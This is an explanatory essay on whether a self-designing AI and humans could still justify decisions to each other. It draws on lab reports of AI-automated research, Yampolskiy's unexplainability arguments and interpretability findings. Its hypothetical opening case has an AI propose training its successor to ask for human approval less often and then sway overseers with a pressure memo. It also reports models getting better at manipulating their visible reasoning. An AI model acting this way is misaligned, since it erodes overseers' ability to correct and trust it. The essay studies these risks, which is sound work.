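# Whether humans and a self-designing AI would still owe each other a justification

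## What is being claimed, and how far AI already designs itself

A self-designing AI is an AI system that makes the main design decisions about its later versions: what data they learn from, what structure they have, and which behaviour their training rewards. No such system exists as of December 2026, although AI companies now use their current models for much of the work of building new ones. If one did exist, and after some generations became far more capable than the people who began the process, would it and humans still owe each other reasons for what they did? Some people think giving reasons would be pointless by then, because the system would be better at deciding. Others think it would be impossible, either because humans could not follow the system's reasons or because human reasons would not influence the system.

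These positions are easy to confuse, and so are several meanings of "giving a reason." A concrete case helps to distinguish them.

### A request for reasons

Suppose an AI company lets its current model plan the training of the next one. The model proposes removing half the training examples that teach its successor to stop and ask a human for approval, and replacing them with examples of long unsupervised projects. The company's overseers, who have to sign off on the change, ask for a justification.

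The system might give its overseers an explanation, an account of how and why a decision came about. For example, it might say that it searched four thousand possible changes, ranked them by how quickly the successor finished its projects, and chose the one that ranked first. The overseers can understand this explanation, and it may be true, but it gives them no reason to think the change is a good idea.

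A justification consists of reasons showing that a decision is right or permissible, addressed to someone who can assess them. Here the system might point out that humans granted every one of the requests in the examples it wants to drop, and that the successor would still ask before doing anything irreversible. Those are reasons in favour of the change, and the overseers can weigh them. They are not how the decision came about, since the search looked only at speed. (A faithful explanation is one that reports the considerations that in fact produced the decision. A sound justification may be nothing of the kind.)

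Or the overseers could test the change without considering the system's reasons for it. They could train a small successor on the new examples, put it in ten thousand situations where it ought to ask for approval, and count how often it asks. This is verification, which means checking that a result is correct, whether or not the checker understands why. If the small successor asks every time, the overseers have learned that the change does no harm in those situations, but not why. In some fields, a system could make checking easier by supplying a certificate, which is evidence, such as a formal proof, that a weaker party can check mechanically.

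Now imagine that the system instead sends a memo stating that a rival company made the same change in the spring and that the overseers' caution delayed the firm by a month last year. If the overseers sign because of the memo, the system has persuaded them. Persuasion means causing someone to accept a conclusion whether or not the reasons given support it. Here nobody has learned how the decision was made, seen a reason why it is right, or checked anything. Conversely, overseers who distrust the system may refuse a change even when they find no fault in an excellent justification for it.

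The definition of justification includes an audience that can assess the reasons. Even a correct proof that satisfies a specialist does not justify a claim to someone who cannot read it. This requirement causes most of the difficulty, because a system that keeps redesigning itself may end up with reasons that no audience can assess.

### Two directions and two claims

Suppose the overseers reject the proposal, and the system asks them in turn why they want its successor to keep stopping for approval. They may owe it an answer if it has moral status, meaning that others must take its interests or claims into account for its own sake. They may also benefit from answering a system without moral status, if their answer can affect what it does next.

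The arguments that justification is unnecessary or impossible depend on who is justifying themselves to whom. Someone who thinks the system's reasons are unnecessary argues that it decides better than people do, so hearing its reasons improves nothing. Someone who thinks the system can't justify itself to humans argues that they couldn't understand its reasons. Someone who thinks human reasons are unnecessary may think that the system already knows anything people could tell it, or that nobody owes a machine anything. Someone who thinks humans can't justify themselves to the system usually means that it could understand their words perfectly but have no goal that gave it cause to act on them.

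The claim that a justification is unnecessary is independent of the claim that it is impossible. A pharmacist can explain how a common painkiller works, though hardly any customer needs to hear it. If an official seizes a family's farm and dies leaving no record of the grounds, the family badly needs a justification that nobody alive can supply. So even if humans could not follow the system, they might still lose something by that, and the excellence of its decisions does not settle whether it could account for them.

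However, "ought implies can", a principle usually traced to Immanuel Kant, means that someone has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Nobody has a duty to be in two cities at once, for example. Likewise, if the system is unable to justify its decisions to humans, it has no duty to do so. This argument is valid regardless of how good the decisions are.

This argument proves less than it seems to, partly because people can be to blame for their own inability. A borrower who gambles away the money cannot repay on the due date, but the lender still has a complaint, at least about the gambling. A system that chose a design for its successor that no human could question would be in a similar position. A deeper problem is that the argument depends on what the duty requires. A system may be unable to justify every decision, but it can always meet a duty to either justify a decision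 or not impose it, by holding back. The dead official's government cannot explain the seizure, but it can return the farm. Whether power over people brings this either-or duty is a question about legitimacy (the right to exercise power over others, as distinct from being good at it), and it belongs with the argument from better results.

### Good's argument, and what "far behind" could mean

The classic reason for expecting a system to get so far ahead comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage, which Good wrote in 1965. It breaks into steps:

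1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would end up far behind.

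The third step follows from the first two. If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer could presumably improve on it, so it also seems safe to assume one round of self-improvement. The argument is weakest where it relies on repeated rounds. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the gains do not shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before it and the process never stops, but the total gain always stays below 20 points.

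The current name for the process is recursive self-improvement: a repeated process in which each AI system builds a more capable successor that is also better at building successors. The shrinking series can satisfy that definition. Recursive self-improvement could therefore happen without an explosion, and which of the two to expect depends on how quickly returns to AI research diminish, which nobody can read off a definition. (Logic also limits how far a system can prove its own reasoning trustworthy, a difficulty that comes up when a system has to justify its successor.)

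Good's conclusion is about ability, and it leaves open whether humans could still judge what the machines do. An intelligence gap, meaning the difference in reasoning ability between two parties, is bounded if the weaker party can still assess the stronger independently, and radical if it cannot. A patient reasons about surgery far worse than a surgeon does, but the gap is bounded because the patient can get a second opinion and look up how many of the surgeon's patients survived. An example from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, illustrates a radical gap. A dog does not want him to leave the house in the morning but has not worked out how to stop him. Zittrain's point was about control, but the dog is no better able to judge whether going to work is a good idea. He also accepts that sceptics have a reasonable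 point. Humans are generalist thinkers, so it is fair to ask whether there are dimensions of intelligence they truly could not fathom, or whether people who talk about "superintelligence" have just assumed so.

Humans may be unable to follow a system's reasoning because it is opaque or because it is incomprehensible. Opaque reasoning is hidden for lack of access or tools, and engineers could reveal it with better tools. Humans could not follow incomprehensible reasoning even with full access. Only incomprehensibility would make justification permanently impossible.

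Today's systems are opaque. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, opens with a section titled "Intellect we don't fully understand". *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Pachocki describes AI as largely grown rather than designed. Repeated optimisation with enormous computing power produces a large model, and researchers then study the result. He compares them to neuroscientists, who understand many individual mechanisms in the brain but cannot fully explain how it produces intelligence.

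That comparison fits opacity, because our understanding of brains is unfinished, and the state of neuroscience gives little reason to think it could never be finished. But although researchers look for signs of bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, Kumari reports that Pachocki thinks this is becoming less useful, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

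### What AI systems contribute to their successors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the fullest accounts of self-design in practice, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, agrees that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. He argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

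The share of code AI writes is a poor guide to self-design. A bricklayer can lay every brick of a house without having designed it. Who chooses the next experiment matters more, and Anthropic has two pieces of evidence on that.

Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026 in which a human researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The useful result is this rise from one model to the next. The scores don't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments where the human had room to improve. On another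 127 moments, where the human's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran this second set to check the judge for bias, and the low figure suggests that the judge was not simply favouring the models' suggestions.

The other piece of evidence is a research project from April 2026, in which agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of progress was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's score alone and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The comparison was uneven, since two people working an ordinary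 week put in perhaps a tenth of those hours. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

OpenAI's figures look similar. Between March and October 2026, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that its agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but bad at writing the software that serves finished models (25%). OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The company still describes humans as central, and its agents struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

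Anthropic's experience is relevant to the overseers in the opening case. Its staff can no longer comfortably read all the code that Claude writes, and human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. A retrospective test found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. Some questions that a human reviewer would once have asked a colleague now pass between two copies of the same system. If recursive self-improvement arrives, Anthropic expects human effort to move mostly to oversight, validation and verification. A change can be verified without anyone knowing why it works, as in the test with the small successor.

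### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined this more closely than other outsiders. It spent 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026, going through Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

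The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they were unaided. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling overall unless staff overestimate their gains or the work is delayed elsewhere, and both are probably true.

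Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, according to the long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized its finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By that account, humans still make the main design decisions, and the system in the opening case remains hypothetical.

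The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they depend on redacted material. Although thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger, METR also cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain about it.

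So readers have METR's judgment and some facts about METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also contradicted its host, Anthropic, by finding that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These facts give readers some reason to trust METR. People rely on this kind of information about a source when they cannot examine the evidence.

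The redacted pages are opaque to outsiders only because outsiders can't see them. Everyone involved is human, and nobody thinks an outside expert would be unable to understand the pages. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the material is commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Anyone can assess that argument without seeing the redacted text. A party that cannot or will not justify a decision may still be able to justify withholding its reasons, and it is not obvious that a much more capable system would lose that option.

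### Doubts about recursive self-improvement

Salvaggio thinks the recent evidence shows less than it appears to. METR's estimate rests on benchmarks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, and AI companies now train their models with rewards for that kind of answer. Progress on such tasks has been steep, but it may not carry over to the other abilities a self-improving system would need. He cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents could not see the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed badly at picking hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and giving up on an approach that was not working.

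This is compatible with the 97% on the supervision problem, where humans had given the agents a score to improve. In the experiment Salvaggio describes, the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as an answer, and they did poorly.

Anthropic replies that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who only choose research directions can steer far more work than before. It adds that models may eventually acquire taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64%, on a sample chosen to be hard for humans, is slight evidence that they may. thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement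 less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck appears. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work and it is not confident in its conclusion.

The word "improvement" is also open to doubt. Salvaggio quotes a line from a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In the Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain makes the related point that someone has to decide what counts as a better system. People might ask each new AI to refine that definition too, and after a few generations its descendants could be quite different from what anyone started with. In the opening case, the search scored each change by speed, and by that measure making fewer requests for approval is an improvement. The overseers were asking whether speed was the right thing to measure,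 and running the search again would not answer that question.

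## The argument that its decisions would be too complex to explain

Some people who expect justification to become impossible think that the system's decisions would be too complex to explain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to prove it. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he makes two claims about superintelligent systems that work in new and unrestricted domains:

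- Unexplainability: for some of the system's decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
- Incomprehensibility: for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

Read literally, these claims are nearly the same, since if no accurate explanation is comprehensible, nobody can understand the accurate ones. But he gives different reasons for them. He bases unexplainability on the size of the decision, which he thinks would still be a problem if the listener were another AI, and incomprehensibility on the limits of human listeners.

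Both claims are about explanations, so a decision with no accurate explanation could still have a good justification. But if Yampolskiy were right, the overseers in the opening case could assess the reasons the system offered for its training change, but could not find out whether those reasons had anything to do with its choice.

### The loan example

Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that uses 100 facts about a loan applicant to approve or refuse the loan. An explanation could list all 100 facts and every weight in the network, but this would be accurate but useless because it amounts to a copy of the network. An explanation could instead give only the one or two facts that mattered most. Yampolskiy considers this inaccurate because the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different if the network had used only those one or two.

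"Accurate" here could mean true or complete. Suppose a simpler system adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. One applicant loses 60 points for missed payments and 40 for her debts, and the other 98 facts in her file could add at most 70 in total. The bank tells her that it refused her because of her missed payments and debts, and that nothing else in her file could have made up for them. This explanation is short and true, although it leaves out 98 facts.

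Suppose another applicant ends at minus 3 after a hundred small gains and losses, none larger than 2 points. Naming two facts would mislead him. The bank could truthfully tell him that he fell just short on many small counts, but this gives him little to dispute or correct. Yampolskiy's dilemma is real for this applicant. The bank weighed the same 100 facts for both applicants, so the number of inputs does not determine whether a decision has a short, true explanation. A neural network also combines its inputs in more complicated ways than adding them up, which makes it harder to tell which of the two applicants a given case resembles.

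### The compression argument

To get from the example to a general result, Yampolskiy treats explanation as lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that a computer can restore the original exactly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
2. A number can encode any decision, together with the model and data that produced it.
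3. So explaining a decision amounts to compressing that number without loss.
4. No method can compress every number without loss.
5. So some decisions have no useful and accurate explanation.

The limit on compression is a theorem, and counting is enough to prove it. Computers store numbers as strings of bits (zeros and ones). There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits. Shortening one by 10 bits or more means replacing it with a string of at most 10 bits, and only 2,047 such strings exist, including the empty one. Each short string can stand for only one original. So at most 2,047 of the 1,048,576 originals can have such a short replacement, which is fewer than 1 in 512. For strings of any length $n$ (from 10 bits up), the fraction is

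$$\frac{2^{n-9}-1}{2^n} < \frac{1}{512}.$$

Fewer than 1 in 524,288 strings of any given length can be compressed by 20 bits or more, however long they are. Rao (2025) applies the same counting argument to explanations in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. At most $2^{k+1}-1$ different functions have a description of $k$ bits or fewer, so there are far too few short descriptions for every function to have one.

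Yampolskiy's argument equates explaining with compressing, which is doubtful. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her isn't asking for enough detail to rebuild its network. Yampolskiy starts from the premise that an explanation should keep only the information relevant to the decision, but his encoding includes all the information. If only a little of it is relevant, a short explanation can include everything relevant.

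Rao's results support this distinction. He proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a whole model must disagree with it on some inputs. But he also proves that a local explanation, which covers only a limited range of cases, can be much simpler and still accurate within that range. The applicant only needs an explanation that holds for applications like hers, so it can fail for a shipping company.

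Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, offer a more careful theorem about whole systems. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that someone could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output for any input, as precisely as they liked. They have no mathematical definition of "interpretable", so they use shortness instead, on the grounds that people can read and remember only so much. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

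$$\text{length of explanation} + \text{prediction error} \geq \text{complexity of the task}.$$

The prediction error measures how badly the AI predicts the right outputs. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, known as Kolmogorov complexity. If the task is complex and the AI makes few errors, the explanation has to be long.

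The required length depends on the outputs. A very short program can print "yes" or "no", so the inequality hardly restricts explanations of the loan system. For a chat system whose replies run to a page, it requires at most about a page of explanation, since a program can always contain the reply itself. The real minimum may be far longer, but the inequality doesn't show that. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Neither conclusion is a reason to stop asking for explanations.

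### Whether real decisions are like random strings

Almost all strings are hard to compress because they have no pattern, like the record of a long series of coin tosses. Rao shows that random functions are similarly unexplainable, because anything much simpler has substantial error. But a bank that approved loans by a patternless rule would be bad at predicting which new applicants would repay. A system that predicts well has found patterns, so its decisions are very unusual among all possible decisions, and a statistic about all possible strings is a poor guide to them.

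Good decisions may still be complex. A system might find a million weak patterns that each improve its predictions slightly, and together they might predict better than any rule short enough to read. I think this is a better argument for Yampolskiy's conclusion than the argument from compression. But whether it holds depends on what the world is like, which we can't determine by counting strings.

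Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A few lines of code can behave in ways that baffle an expert, while anyone can use a long railway timetable. In the opening case, the overseers already know which of four thousand changes the system picked, which takes only 12 bits to specify, but they still want to know why it picked that one.

Even if some of a system's decisions had no short explanation, the counting argument would not show which ones. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string. So if the system told its overseers that a particular training change was too complex to explain, the counting argument would not support that claim, and the overseers could reasonably ask for evidence about that change.

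Yampolskiy accepts that people fail his standard too. He cites experiments on split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. These patients often make up explanations for what they have just done. Most people also cannot explain how they recognise a face. He concludes that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence.

If humans can't fully explain their own decisions either, complexity isn't a special obstacle between humans and AI. No judge could report the activity of every brain cell behind a ruling, but judges still give reasons, and higher courts overturn rulings when the reasons are bad. If justification required a complete and accurate account of the process, nobody would ever have justified anything. Split-brain patients, who sometimes explain their own actions fluently but wrongly, are better evidence for a different worry, that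 a more capable system's explanations may be fluent but false, and humans may not be able to believe them.

### Yampolskiy's replies

One response is that the system could limit itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that it would then not always make the best decision, which could have safety consequences. He says people should discourage limiting the system this way.

He is right that ruling out options can't improve the best one available. But the loss may be tiny. If the ten best training changes are within a fraction of a percent of each other in speed, and the system can explain one of them, the overseers lose almost nothing by insisting on it. In other cases the loss could be enormous, and whether an explanation is worth that much is a question for the argument from better results. The objection is also no longer that the system can't make decisions it can explain,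 but that limiting it to them could worsen the results. If the system could have made a decision it could explain, but chose another because it scored higher, the lack of an explanation is a consequence of that choice.

Another response is that a simplified explanation may be good enough. Yampolskiy replies that simplifications can mislead, and that there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it. In his example, a five-year-old asks where babies come from, and a parent may talk about a seed and an egg or say that a stork brings them. He also warns that an advanced system could tailor convincing lies to each listener's weaknesses.

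Still, the seed and the egg are a better answer to the child than the stork, which is false. They leave out nearly all of the biology, but a child who later learns about DNA will not have to give them up. A simplification is acceptable if it is true and the missing details would not change what the listener ought to conclude. The bank's answer to the first applicant passes this test, but naming two facts to the second applicant does not. Humans may not be able to apply the test to a far more capable system's explanations without help.

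### What the borrowed theorems prove

For incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy adds arguments about what human minds can hold. He treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct, such as a chess program showing that its queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. In the terms used here that is a justification, since the program may have found the move in some other way. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, so some are too long for anyone to read. But people can split a long proof into parts or let a machine check it, which may be enough for verification. (Lacking the concepts to understand a proof is a separate problem from its length.)

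He also applies the pigeonhole principle to minds. If you put eleven letters into ten pigeonholes, at least one hole gets two or more. Likewise, a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot have a separate state for every state of a sufficiently larger mind. This proves that a human could not mirror the larger mind in full detail, but it leaves open whether a human could understand it. Engineers understand memory chips with billions of cells without picturing each one, because the cells all work the same way.

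Another theorem, from the University of Richmond computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, concerns halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Roughly as Charlesworth (2014) summarises it in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, if an agent can correctly deduce certain correctness properties of a piece of software, it can also correctly deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems. So if the software does have that ability, the agent cannot correctly deduce those properties.

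Charlesworth's theorem does limit what anyone can prove about software as capable as themselves. But it covers a system's overall reliability on one class of problems, and Yampolskiy uses it to suggest that a system could not explain itself. The theorem does not prevent an agent from explaining why it refused a loan. Charlesworth's original version used the word "understand", which he removed in 2014 to make the theorem clearer. He also warns readers to interpret its terms only by their technical definitions.

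Finally, Yampolskiy draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about. But without that requirement, one could also map lunch orders onto conjectures and infer that some of them have no explanation. And if the question is only how a program reached its output, a complete record of its steps is a proof that it did so, even if the record is tedious to read.

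In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for proof, and on explanation he has a proof that nobody can losslessly compress every string. His case that nobody could give humans the explanations they actually want rests on not seeing a way to do it, and evidence about real systems could weaken it.

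### Opaque or incomprehensible?

Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a common belief that as a system becomes more complex, faithful explanations of it grow until they are useless. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts, can test this belief on existing models.

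The smallest of these parts are neurons, which each produce a single number. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and a famous one in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. From 2023, researchers tried to untangle the concepts by looking for meaningful combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025 they were disappointed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams mapped the same AI differently, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" could respond to text unrelated to God. Either incomprehensible models or bad tools could explain these results.

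Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped establish the older view, now blames mostly the tools and some design faults in early networks. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. He also describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

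The older model GPT-2 XL is a useful comparison because the network has not changed. In 2023 Cammarata's project could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Some of the increase may come from a different standard of success. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi makes a similar point about the larger jump from 1.7% to 90%, which is not a like-for-like comparison. But if better tools account for even part of the rise, some of what looked incomprehensible in 2023 could be understood after all.

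Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. With a loose definition, a vague enough description can fit almost anything.

One way to deal with vague descriptions is to test what they predict. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage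 that such a replacement could have repaired. The result applies to strong activations, but these matter most to the model's predictions, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

In November, Anthropic published supporting evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron that is active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, so its uses are more closely related than its activations alone suggest. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but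 those neurons generally represented related concepts.

These results are good evidence against the idea that present models are made of parts no human could understand, but much weaker evidence that humans can understand a whole decision. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone could label both neurons correctly without noticing the plan.

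Some connections between a model's parts can make a computation hard to understand even when every part has a clear meaning. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections of this kind, which look important but are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that counterintuitive associations between concepts recur across different models and influence the models' behaviour. They call these associations "not-fully-intelligible", which is the closest this evidence comes to incomprehensibility. Still, researchers can keep studying associations that recur across models, and may yet make sense of them.

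It is also unclear how far the findings extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how readable a model looks depends on the prompts used to study it, and notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

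AI may speed up this work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small model's weights alone that its developers had trained it to play Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The models it examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thinks a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models is still a long way off. If AI systems do most of the interpreting, humans will also need a reason to trust their reports.

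Cammarata's work on image models suggests that readability depends partly on design. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. Engineers had invented those features only to help deep networks learn better. He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, which is the opposite of what the sceptics would predict, at least for individual neurons.

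A self-designing AI would choose the architecture of each successor, so it might choose a design that no human could follow over a readable one. Like the borrower who gambled, it would then be partly to blame for its inability to explain its decisions. The overseers could object when it proposed the design, before anyone built the system.

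## The argument that humans would lack the concepts

Even a short explanation is useless to a listener who lacks one of the ideas in it. "The fungus is contagious" is only four words long, but no simplification would make an ant understand it. Some people expect that humans would eventually be in the same position with a self-designing AI, unable to follow even a short statement of its reasons, however much time they had.

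### Humans who serve ants

No one can give an example of an idea that no human could have, because a human would have to think of it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gets around this with an analogy. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve ants' interests, as the ants conceive of those interests, and writes short memoirs by the humans who might have resulted. He mainly asks whether the ants could have given instructions that turned out well, but several of the memoirs also show what the humans could and could not have told the ants.

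In one memoir, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to ant colonies, and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would prefer to have no humans around if they understood this arrangement, but they cannot form the concept of an anteater farm. Conitzer contrasts this with the well-known story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which people could have foreseen or at least understood afterwards. Nobody could explain to the ants what went wrong, even afterwards, so the ants cannot object.

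In another memoir, the humans may help the ants only by studying the world and telling them what they learn. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, though the ants sometimes can't escape a predator even when warned. They cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. Conitzer has in mind proposals to build AI that only answers questions.

A third group of humans is allowed to act on theories that ants can't understand, as long as ants would recognise the action itself. These humans steer infected ants away from the colony. But ants wouldn't recognise an antifungal drug, so the humans aren't allowed to develop one, and many colonies collapse. The ants suffer an enormous loss of the kind that Yampolskiy feared from limiting a system to decisions it can explain.

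In the last memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council has given up discussing this with the ants and interprets their behaviour instead. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can see other colonies develop. Its members disagreed about this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would be different creatures. The members give reasons only to one another. No ant can assess these reasons, so even excellent ones don't justify anything to the ants.

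### From ants to humans

The memoirs suggest an argument about justification:

1. To justify a decision to people, a system has to give reasons in concepts that they have or can learn.
2. A far more capable system would make some decisions for reasons that involve concepts humans cannot learn.
3. For some of those decisions, no other reasons, in concepts that humans do have, would let them assess the decision.
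4. So the system could not justify those decisions to humans.

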